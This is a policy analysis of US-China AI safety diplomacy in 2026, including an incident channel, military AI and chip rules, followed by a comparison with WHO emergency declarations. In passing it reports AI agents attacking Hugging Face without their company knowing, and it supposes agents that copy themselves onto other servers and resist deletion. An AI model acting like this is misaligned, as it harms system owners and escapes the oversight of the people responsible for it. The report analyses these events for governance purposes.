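The speech was less hostile to cooperation than some headlines suggested. Trump told APEC that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" and that people had to watch it. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he called for the two countries to cooperate on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, when he met Xi that afternoon. The next day he described the guardrails as something "the two of us" would do. He seems to object much more to rules that other countries write for America than to deals he makes himself. Xi also asked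 for coordination between the two countries at their meeting, so the leaders were closer on that point than on global governance.

### Whether the incident channel exists yet

Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump on 24 September, the day his talks with Xi began in Washington. He said AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". The next day, the White House announced the dialogue and the channel.

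*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' descriptions of the agreement, which use nearly the same words. The American version calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese version calls them the AI Dialogue, although the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. Neither version defines "incident".

The US and China still had to decide what counts as an incident and who would respond on each side, according to Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. An incident might be a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash. A diplomat, a general and a computer security official would each respond very differently.

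Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, thinks a channel between the American and Chinese governments could help if AI agents got into either country's sensitive infrastructure. Without one, he wrote, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

Suppose AI agents from an American company break into a hospital network in Shanghai, and a Chinese official uses the new channel to ask whether this is an attack. To answer usefully, the American official must find out whose agents they are, whether anybody ordered the break-in and who can stop it. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An American official who received such a call during that week could honestly have said only that he did not know, and Chinese officials would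 have had little reason to believe him, since the United States also employs hackers.

Kennedy and Khrushchev could expect to know whether their own forces had launched a missile, but a channel for AI incidents depends on companies quickly noticing what their agents have done and telling the government. The accord of 29 September might help, but companies can ignore it.

AFP reported before the Shenzhen summit that the two governments would work out the details there, but they apparently did not. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. The American government had not published its own account by the following day, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. When Trump announced the joint guardrails on 20 November, he did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, as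 KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes.

The understanding about military AI is more specific but no more official. Bessent described it to CNBC after the trip, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. It goes beyond Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. Someone would have to decide which operations count as major, and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds has really taken part in the decision.

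Public evidence suggests that the two governments have agreed to have a channel but not on how to use it. Officials may have agreed on more in private, and a channel can work without publicity. Before the summit, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

### A danger answered with a race

In an interview broadcast on 8 November by the CBS programme "60 Minutes", the columnist Ross Douthat asked Trump whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. Trump said that the risks were manageable and that he did not mind guardrails, "but I don't wanna put us in a deep second position".

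According to Lautier in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, Douthat also reminded Trump that some industry leaders put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 10%. Trump replied that China would have the technology anyway and that the danger was not as real as people claimed. He also said, wrongly, that China had no guardrails. China has detailed rules on AI, and some Chinese companies have deliberately reduced their models' hacking abilities. Douthat objected that Beijing had the guardrails of a totalitarian state, and Trump answered that whatever Xi says is law there.

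Trump's exchange with Douthat is the clearest case of a leader responding to a warning about AI with an argument about competition between states. When Douthat asked about the survival of humanity, Trump talked about the United States' position in the AI race.

But Trump had wanted to win the race long before the incidents, and he dismissed the danger instead of using it as a reason to hurry. The exchange therefore does not show that the warning made him want to go faster.

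Bessent came closer to doing that. On 20 November he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He used a danger from AI as a reason to develop more of it, but the danger he named came from China, not from the American agents that had broken into Hugging Face. If the summer's incidents had made Americans more afraid of AI that can hack, he may have been directing that fear towards a rival. But he gave no sign of having the incidents in mind, and he could equally have made the same argument without them.

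Trump's belief that America was winning may have helped the talks. He told reporters on 26 September that the United States led China by at least a year and perhaps two (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He used the lead as a reason not to share technology and said that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". Chan thinks the same confidence gave Trump more room to approve discussions about safety. This agrees with the models in which a competitor with a comfortable lead takes more care. But the estimate that Chinese companies were only 100 days behind in June suggests that Trump may have been wrong. If so, a false belief may have helped make cooperation possible, and another success like DeepSeek's could undo that cooperation.

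### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also covered data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips had been able to train its models on them in another country. The Associated Press reported that experts thought this loophole had given China access to billions of dollars' worth of chips (*APEC serves as a backdrop*, WFTV, 2026).

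China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. An obvious one was to resume its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, since the ban's suspension was due to expire at the end of the month. These minerals are used in electronics and weapons.

The rule is the strongest evidence of competition in the record, but the agents' attacks probably had little to do with it. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to control remote access to chips in September 2024, nearly two years before the attack on Hugging Face. The United States had also announced at least five rounds of new chip restrictions between October 2022 and April 2025. If the timing had been random, the chance of another round in any four-month period would have been close to 50%. Trump loosened some restrictions afterwards, so the chance may have been lower by 2026, but a chip rule could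 still easily have followed four months of incidents by coincidence.

Officials can rarely write an export rule in a few days, so they had probably been preparing this one for longer. The administration was divided over chip sales to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favoured them, while Bessent was more wary.

Huang's absence was brief. Nvidia's board reappointed him on 23 November, and Trump confirmed that he and other officials had worked behind the scenes for his return, according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that security officials had taken over AI policy. Huang was suspected of a damaging tie to China, yet the president had helped him return to the head of the industry's most important company and said he had enough information to know that Huang was not a threat.

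Chinese buyers were ordering few of the H200 chips they could still get with a licence. Bessent attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips. That effort began long before July, so the low orders do not show that Beijing sped it up because of the incidents.

### What else could explain the cooperation

The cooperative measures can also be explained in other ways. Trump and Xi had planned to meet often in 2026 regardless of what AI agents did. They had met in Beijing in May. On 1 July, ten days before the attack on Hugging Face, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that sources expected them to meet again in Miami in December, a few weeks after meeting in Shenzhen.

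American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI's risks in Geneva in May 2024. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the September summit, Xi said the two sides could "continue" their AI dialogue. The White House called the dialogue newly established, but its fact sheet referred to the "next" exchange.

Both leaders also wanted to protect a trade truce. The day before the September talks began, they agreed to extend it by two months, to 10 January 2027. An AI channel is easy to agree to and gives each of them something to announce while tariffs and chips remain in dispute. The governments also promised in September to sign an agreement on crisis communication between their armed forces. The talks thus already covered how to avoid accidental conflict, and AI may simply have been added to that discussion.

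Trump's change of tone in November had domestic causes as well. Republicans lost control of Congress that month, and Trump told Douthat he would "absolutely" work with Democrats on AI safety. Voters from both parties had opposed the unrestricted building of data centres. Technical outages were also increasing across the country, and Trump replaced the White House's cyber director because of them. KJZZ mentions the outages as background to Trump's announcement of joint guardrails but does not attribute them to AI agents.

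The elections could lead to both restraints on American laboratories and stricter chip controls. Democrats such as Ansari want the restraints, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that studies conflicts, expects the new Congress to press for the chip controls too. A legislator who thinks powerful AI is dangerous in anyone's hands can want both for that reason.

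Comparing each measure with the problem it addresses still gives some evidence about causes. Governments would want a channel for AI incidents after agents had attacked real systems, and the 2024 Geneva talks had not produced one. Trump had called the danger a hoax earlier in September, so some pressure must have changed what he was willing to sign. The incidents explain the form of the agreement well, although they are not needed to explain why the leaders met or got on. Tighter limits on rented chips, by contrast, would have done nothing to stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the agents ran on an American company's computers.

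### Two policies at once

By late November, the United States was cooperating with China on accidents while competing with it on computing power, and the same people were often responsible for both. Bessent spoke for the administration about exchanging tests and keeping humans in control of weapons. His department and the State Department had also helped draft the chip limits. He saw no conflict and said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

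A government can want both a faster programme and fewer accidents, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons, but the two policies can interfere with each other. Agreeing on tests requires each side to reveal something about its models to the other, and Trump had said that a country in the lead should not open up. Washington had also just restricted China's access to chips, three days before a friendly summit.

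The record therefore shows both cooperation and competition, with little sign that the incidents turned one into the other. The agents' link to the incident channel is plausible, but their link to the chip rule is weak. American policy was already competitive before July and stayed so despite the warnings. Xi asked for coordination, and none of China's reported measures was an attempt to speed up in response to the incidents. However, a secret programme would not appear in news reports, and four months is a short time to start one.

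Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December. WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) places the summit at Trump National Doral, the Trump family's golf resort near Miami. On 2 December, the main uncertainty in news reports was whether Vladimir Putin would attend in person, according to Gândul's *Trump confirmă participarea Rusiei la summitul G20 de la Miami* (2026). Trump and Xi could use their meeting to define an AI incident and name the offices that will answer a call. If they don't, the next deadline is 10 January, when the trade truce ends, a week after the new Congress takes office.

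## What a formally declared emergency does: the WHO's record and an AI equivalent

American and Chinese officials have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents but have not defined what counts as one. Health officials faced a similar problem two decades ago. The International Health Regulations let the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) declare a *public health emergency of international concern*, or PHEIC. The regulations cover 196 countries, according to the WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). Margaret Chan made the first such declaration in April 2009, over swine flu. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus made one in May 2026, over Ebola in Congo and Uganda.

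### One official decides

A government that finds an outbreak has to ask four questions. Is it serious? Is it unusual or unexpected? Could it spread abroad? Might other countries restrict travel or trade because of it? If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours.

The Director-General can then declare an emergency if the event is extraordinary, puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease, and may need a coordinated response. He consults the affected governments and an Emergency Committee of outside experts, but the decision is his. In July 2022 Tedros declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it. He declared the Ebola emergency on 17 May 2026 and convened the committee two days later, according to WHO's *Emergency Committee Recommendations Regarding the Epidemic of Ebola Virus* (2026).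 The committee agreed with him.

The WHO's director-general declared the emergency when laboratories had confirmed only ten cases, according to TimesLIVE's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda health emergency of international concern* (2026). But 8 of the first 13 samples had tested positive, the virus had already crossed a border, and there was no approved vaccine for this strain.

A declaration lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations, which governments are free to ignore. A government that goes further than he advises and seriously disrupts travel or trade is supposed to send the WHO its scientific reasons within 48 hours, but it faces no penalty if it doesn't. The international law blog Völkerrechtsblog points out that governments and experts still treat the recommendations as authoritative.

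In 2024 the member countries added a higher level of alarm, the *pandemic emergency*, which Think Global Health traces to the slow response to COVID-19. It applies to an infectious disease that requires rapid international action and is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting economies, or is at high risk of doing so. In May 2026 Tedros judged that Ebola did not reach this level. The amendments give the WHO no new powers, according to the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries. The latest push to amend the regulations came from the United States, according to *The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations*. The United States then rejected the amendments in 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026.

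### Too many emergencies or too few

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, in *WHO decides on the exception?* (2014), treat these declarations as securitization by an international body. The WHO has no police or army, but its head can decide that an emergency exists and what governments should do about it. In securitization theory's terms, the speaker is the head of the WHO, the audience is the world's governments, and the referent object is everyone who might fall ill.

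The WHO first used this kind of authority during the SARS outbreak of 2003, before its members had given it a mandate to do so. It publicly criticised China for hiding cases and advised travellers to stay away from parts of China and Canada. Fewer than 1,000 people died, governments considered the response a success, and two years later they wrote similar powers into the regulations. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen warn of an *emergency trap*, in which the powers officials gain in one crisis make it easier and more tempting to declare the next one.

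The main example is swine flu. In early May 2009 the WHO removed from its website a statement that a flu pandemic causes enormous numbers of deaths. On 11 June it declared a pandemic. Twenty-two European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccines if this happened, and the declaration directly activated 11 of those contracts. Governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine. The WHO had also kept the names of its Emergency Committee members secret, and many of them turned out to have close ties to drug companies. A review committee found no direct evidence that the companies had influenced the decision, but it criticised the secrecy.

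The Director-General had to decide before anyone knew how severe the flu would be, so the unused vaccines don't show that she was wrong. Later researchers estimated that it killed over 150,000 people in its first year, most of them under 65. The better criticism is about procedure. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen suggest that one body should decide whether there is an emergency and another should decide how to respond, so that nobody can gain power by declaring one.

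Wenham (2019), in *The oversecuritization of global health*, worries that "crying wolf" about health security could make people stop listening and weaken the response to a real catastrophe. Campaigners have described migration, salty food and even Brexit as threats to health security, hoping for attention and money, though she thought none of these attempts had succeeded. Another attempt came in May 2026, when a commission convened by the WHO's own European office asked the WHO to declare climate change a PHEIC, according to Arete News' *WHO-backed commission urges climate emergency declaration* (2026).

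The emergency trap is not automatic, though. During the Ebola epidemic that began in Congo in 2018, the committee met four times before the WHO declared an emergency, and Wenham thinks the legal criteria had been satisfied long before. If she is right, officials who can raise an alarm can also raise it too late. She suggests the delay may reflect fatigue, although that outbreak also differed from earlier ones.

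Wenham wants to keep security language because it has brought results. The United States alone provided $5.4 billion in emergency money for the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. She considers the health regulations one of the best examples of international cooperation on any subject, and doubts that governments would have agreed to them without seeing disease as a security problem.

### Whether governments kept cooperating

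The Ebola emergency of 2014 offers some support for her view. Chan declared the emergency on 8 August. On 18 September the United Nations Security Council called the outbreak a threat to international peace and security in Resolution 2177, which more than 130 countries sponsored. The United States, China, Britain, France, Germany and Canada all sent military personnel. Foreign forces built treatment centres and trained health workers. Wenham reports that these forces were broadly considered pivotal in ending the outbreak. Soldiers took a leading role without their governments racing each other, so military involvement need not lead to competition.

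Resolution 2177 also asked governments to lift their travel and border restrictions, but many kept them or added new ones. Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare later found that 58 of 187 countries had exceeded or disregarded the WHO's travel advice. Forty-three of them effectively barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola.

The political scientist Catherine Worsnop attributes such barriers largely to domestic politics. A travel ban is quick and visible, and foreigners bear much of the burden, so it appeals to a government that wants to show voters it is protecting them. She also argues that fear of barriers gives governments a reason to delay reporting outbreaks.

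COVID-19 was a much harder test. Tedros declared an emergency on 30 January 2020 and advised against restricting travel or trade. The next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. By the end of March, according to Pew, more than nine in ten people lived in a country that restricted foreign arrivals.

Ignoring the WHO's advice was uncooperative, but some of those governments may have had better judgement than the WHO. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated in *Science* that the travel ban around Wuhan cut the number of cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February, although it delayed the epidemic in the rest of China by only three to five days. New Zealand closed its borders and had very few deaths for two years.

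The travel bans of November 2021 are harder to defend. South African scientists reported a new variant to the WHO on 24 November. Britain announced the next day that it would stop flights from six southern African countries, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed their own bans. South Africa complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill in detecting variants. Dutch officials then found the variant, by then called Omicron, in samples taken in the Netherlands before South Africa's report. The United States lifted its ban at the end of December, when Omicron was already spreading widely there.

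During the 2026 Ebola outbreak, the WHO again told governments not to close borders, saying such measures "are usually implemented out of fear and have no basis in science" (Asianet Newsable's *Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda declared a public health emergency by WHO*). The United States barred most foreigners who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, and later extended the ban to permanent residents. Canada, India, Kenya and Thailand were among the countries that tightened screening or entry rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Rare Ebola Strain Border Panic Triggers Swift US Travel Bans* (2026).

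Uganda both faced restrictions and imposed them. Muhumuza's *Uganda Closes Its Border With DR Congo* (2026) reports that Uganda shut the border on 27 May, after Congolese patients had exposed its health workers to the virus. It made exceptions for cargo, humanitarian aid and the outbreak response. In Kampala on 8 June, Tedros asked other countries to lift their restrictions on Uganda because it was reporting its cases openly (allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026)). In October, Uganda barred people who had been in Congo from changing planes at its airports, after a traveller who had passed through Uganda tested positive in Nigeria, according to allAfrica's *Ebola* (2026).

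These cases do not show that declarations cause restrictions. Governments would probably close some borders against Ebola whatever the WHO called it, and in November 2021 they reacted to a scientific report, not a new declaration, as the COVID-19 emergency had been declared almost two years earlier. Declarations do seem to bring in money and staff, but they have been much less effective at persuading frightened governments not to protect themselves at other countries' expense.

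### Both a virus and a vaccine

Most governments gain nothing from a virus, although biological weapons programmes are an exception. Generals who hear about an Ebola outbreak in another country therefore rarely want the virus themselves, but they might well want an AI agent that can break into computers. Travel bans are attempts to keep a danger out, so they provide little evidence about whether a warning about AI could start a race between states.

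Vaccines and medical supplies are a better comparison, because governments wanted them and there were not enough. By April 2020, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of goods such as masks, according to the World Trade Organization. In March 2021 Italy used a new European Union rule to block 250,000 vaccine doses bound for Australia. India sharply reduced vaccine exports that spring during a severe wave of infections at home. India was the main supplier to COVAX, a scheme to share vaccines between countries. COVAX had hoped to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022.

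Governments also raced to be first with a vaccine. In August 2020 Russia approved one before large-scale trials had begun, and named it Sputnik V. It later seemed to work well, and competition between countries and companies helped the world get several good vaccines within about a year. Unlike a vaccine, which protects people even when a rival makes it, a rival's AI system may endanger them. AI is both dangerous, like the virus, and desirable, like the vaccine, so declaring an AI emergency could lead governments to shut out foreign systems while hurrying to build their own.

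An AI hazard can also be harder for outsiders to detect than an outbreak. People with Ebola turn up in hospitals, and a laboratory in any country can identify the virus from a blood sample. Since SARS, the WHO has been able to use unofficial reports when a government keeps quiet. A dangerous AI system may exist only inside a company in a rival country, and the evidence may be in logs that only its employees can read. Even OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face.

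Protective measures are also more likely to look hostile in an AI emergency than in a health emergency. When the United States bars travellers from Uganda during an outbreak, nobody thinks it is trying to stop Ugandan medical research. If it responded to an AI accident in Shanghai by cutting off chip exports, Chinese officials would suspect it of trying to hold back a competitor.

The reporting problem carries over to AI more directly. Tedros warned in May 2026 that travel restrictions could discourage countries from being open about cases (Tasamba, 2026, *World Health Organization chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*). An AI company or its government would face the same temptation to say nothing.

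### Proposals for an AI emergency

The closest proposal to a PHEIC for AI comes from a Global Business Outlook commentary, *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency*. It defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that arises from the development, use or malfunction of AI, risks severe harm across borders, and is too much for any one country to handle. This resembles the health definition but also covers events where AI involvement is only suspected. Including them would be useful because investigators may need days to tell an AI agent from a human hacker, but it would also let a government blame a rival's AI before it had proof.

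*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, starts from the premise that perhaps only a crisis can make rapid global cooperation on AI politically possible. It therefore proposes that diplomats draft agreements now and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement, until governments are ready to approve them. Meanwhile, existing bodies could prepare for emergencies within their own mandates without waiting for governments to agree.

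*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) goes furthest. This draft treaty would ban the development of human-level AI, and governments would prepare and test ways to detect dangerous development quickly and halt it.

| Proposal | Who would act | What would trigger action | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Business Outlook | A global coordinator, with technical and disaster experts | Agreed signs of severe harm across borders, proven or credibly suspected | An international alert; possibly slower AI services or manual control of infrastructure |
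| Wilkinson and colleagues | Existing bodies, such as the Financial Stability Board or the UN's technology office | A crisis within the body's mandate | Prepared protocols, and draft treaties ready for approval |
| Draft treaty of 2023 | Governments that have joined | Dangerous AI development or the spread of dangerous systems | A halt |

The containment measures in the table's first row come from *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, which seems to be another version of the same commentary. It also recommends that governments and companies be able to exchange essential information within minutes, and that they keep radio or other older equipment in case digital networks fail.

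The response to Chernobyl gives some support to Wilkinson and colleagues' finding that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. After the accident in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments had picked up the fallout. Five months later, countries adopted a convention requiring governments to notify other countries of nuclear accidents that could affect them. They could move fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed.

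The paper also finds that responses stall when people dispute who has authority. This would be a serious problem for AI, since either the United States or China could veto a Security Council declaration. A scientific body would be more independent, but the UN's scientific panel on AI covers only non-military uses. Several bodies might also declare emergencies separately. In August 2024 Africa's public health agency declared an emergency over mpox a day before the WHO did. Global Strategy Lab's *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency?* describes this as a regional body asserting its authority. The two agencies agreed about mpox, but an American and a Chinese AI agency might each declare an emergency about the other country's companies.

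### How to warn without starting a race

Suppose an American company finds that its agents can copy themselves onto other companies' servers and resist deletion. If the government simply announces this, Chinese officials may conclude that they need similar agents. The people writing the announcement could try to make that conclusion less likely.

Emergency warnings could describe the hazard without naming the country. A warning that "agents are spreading through a flaw in this server software" gives readers something to fix, while "American agents can take over foreign servers" sounds like a boast or a threat. The WHO tried this approach when it advised scientists in 2015 not to name new diseases after places, and again in 2021 when it gave COVID-19 variants Greek letters. The change may have reduced insults, but governments still banned travellers from southern Africa because they knew who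 had reported Omicron. Leaving out names also makes a company less accountable, and defenders may need to know whose agents to look for.

Private notice could work better. The American government could tell Chinese officials about the flaw a few days before it told the public, so that both countries could repair their servers before criminals learned of it. Chinese officials would also have less reason to think that the Americans were hiding a weapon. Computer security researchers do something similar when they give a software company time, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. The health regulations also let the WHO keep some governments' reports confidential while it assesses them.

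A government told privately about a flaw might use it to attack someone, and the public remains exposed in the meantime. Chinese laboratories had worked out the genome of the new coronavirus, which other countries needed to design tests, more than a week before one of them published it in January 2020. A fixed deadline for publication would limit the delay, though 90 days would be far too long for AI agents that were already spreading.

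Technical criteria agreed beforehand would make it harder for Beijing to claim that Washington had timed a warning to suit itself. The two governments might agree, for example, to issue a warning whenever an AI system spreads to computers in a second country without permission. But criteria are hard to write for dangers nobody has seen. According to Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, the people revising the health regulations tried several ways of defining an emergency for unknown diseases and found them inadequate, which is partly why so much depends on the Director-General's judgement.

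Precise criteria can also fail when people need them. The World Bank's insurance scheme for epidemic responses paid nothing for the Congolese epidemic that began in 2018, which killed more than 2,200 people, because too few had died in a second country to meet its criteria. AI criteria would also go out of date. The draft treaty of 2023 says its limits on computing power will probably need lowering as algorithms improve.

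Graded levels would let officials report a modest problem without suggesting a catastrophe. In January 2020 the WHO's Emergency Committee was divided over COVID-19 and asked for an intermediate level of alert. The WHO declared an emergency a week later. Wenham proposes separate terms for concerns, risks, threats and crises, with "global health emergency" reserved for the worst events. For AI, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes that China link tests for dangerous abilities to tiers of safety measures planned in advance. This is a national plan, but two countries could compare their tiers.

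People may ignore the lower levels. The American government's colour-coded terrorism alert, used from 2002 to 2011, never fell to either of its two lowest levels and gave most citizens little idea of what to do. Automatic consequences can also cause trouble, as when a pandemic declaration activated vaccine contracts in 2009. For AI, what the levels measure also matters. If level four means "can do the work of an expert hacker", announcing that an American model has reached it also implies that China's models have not. Levels based on the harm done or the number of countries affected would reveal less about national power, but the warnings would come only after some of the harm had happened.

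None of this helps if the country with the problem doesn't report it. Suppose a government that reports an accident loses 10 from the restrictions that follow and gains 2 from foreign help, for a net loss of 8. If it hides the accident, there is a 50% chance that others find out, in which case it loses the same 10 from restrictions and a further 4 in trust. The expected loss from hiding is therefore 7, so the government hides the accident. If other countries promise to limit the loss from restrictions to 6 for governments that report, the net loss from reporting falls to 4 and reporting becomes the better choice. Raising the chance of discovery to 60% would also be enough, because the expected loss from hiding would then be 8.4, compared with the original 8 from reporting.

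For AI, such protection might be a promise not to use a reported accident as grounds for sanctions or chip controls. The health record suggests that this promise would be hard to keep. The regulations already call for governments to avoid unnecessary restrictions, but South Africa still faced them in 2021 despite its openness. American officials could also tighten chip controls and give a different reason. Too much protection might lead companies to take more risks because they would expect no consequences. Independent detection, for instance by companies that share records of attacks on their servers, requires less trust between governments, so it may be easier to arrange.

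Finally, a warning can include specific advice. Governments that don't know what to do about a danger may decide that building the same system faster is safest. In 2009 most wealthy countries followed the WHO's advice to order vaccines, but in 2014, 2020 and 2026 many governments ignored its advice not to restrict travel. This suggests that governments are more willing to follow advice to add protection than advice to do without it, although the cases are few and the diseases were very different.

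A request to repair a server flaw is therefore more likely to succeed than a request to pause AI development. China would benefit from repairing its servers even if the United States did nothing, but it would want proof that the Americans had stopped before it paused its own work. But a repair deals with only one accident. If the real danger is how fast both countries are building more capable agents, officials who ask only for what rivals will readily do may leave most of that danger in place.
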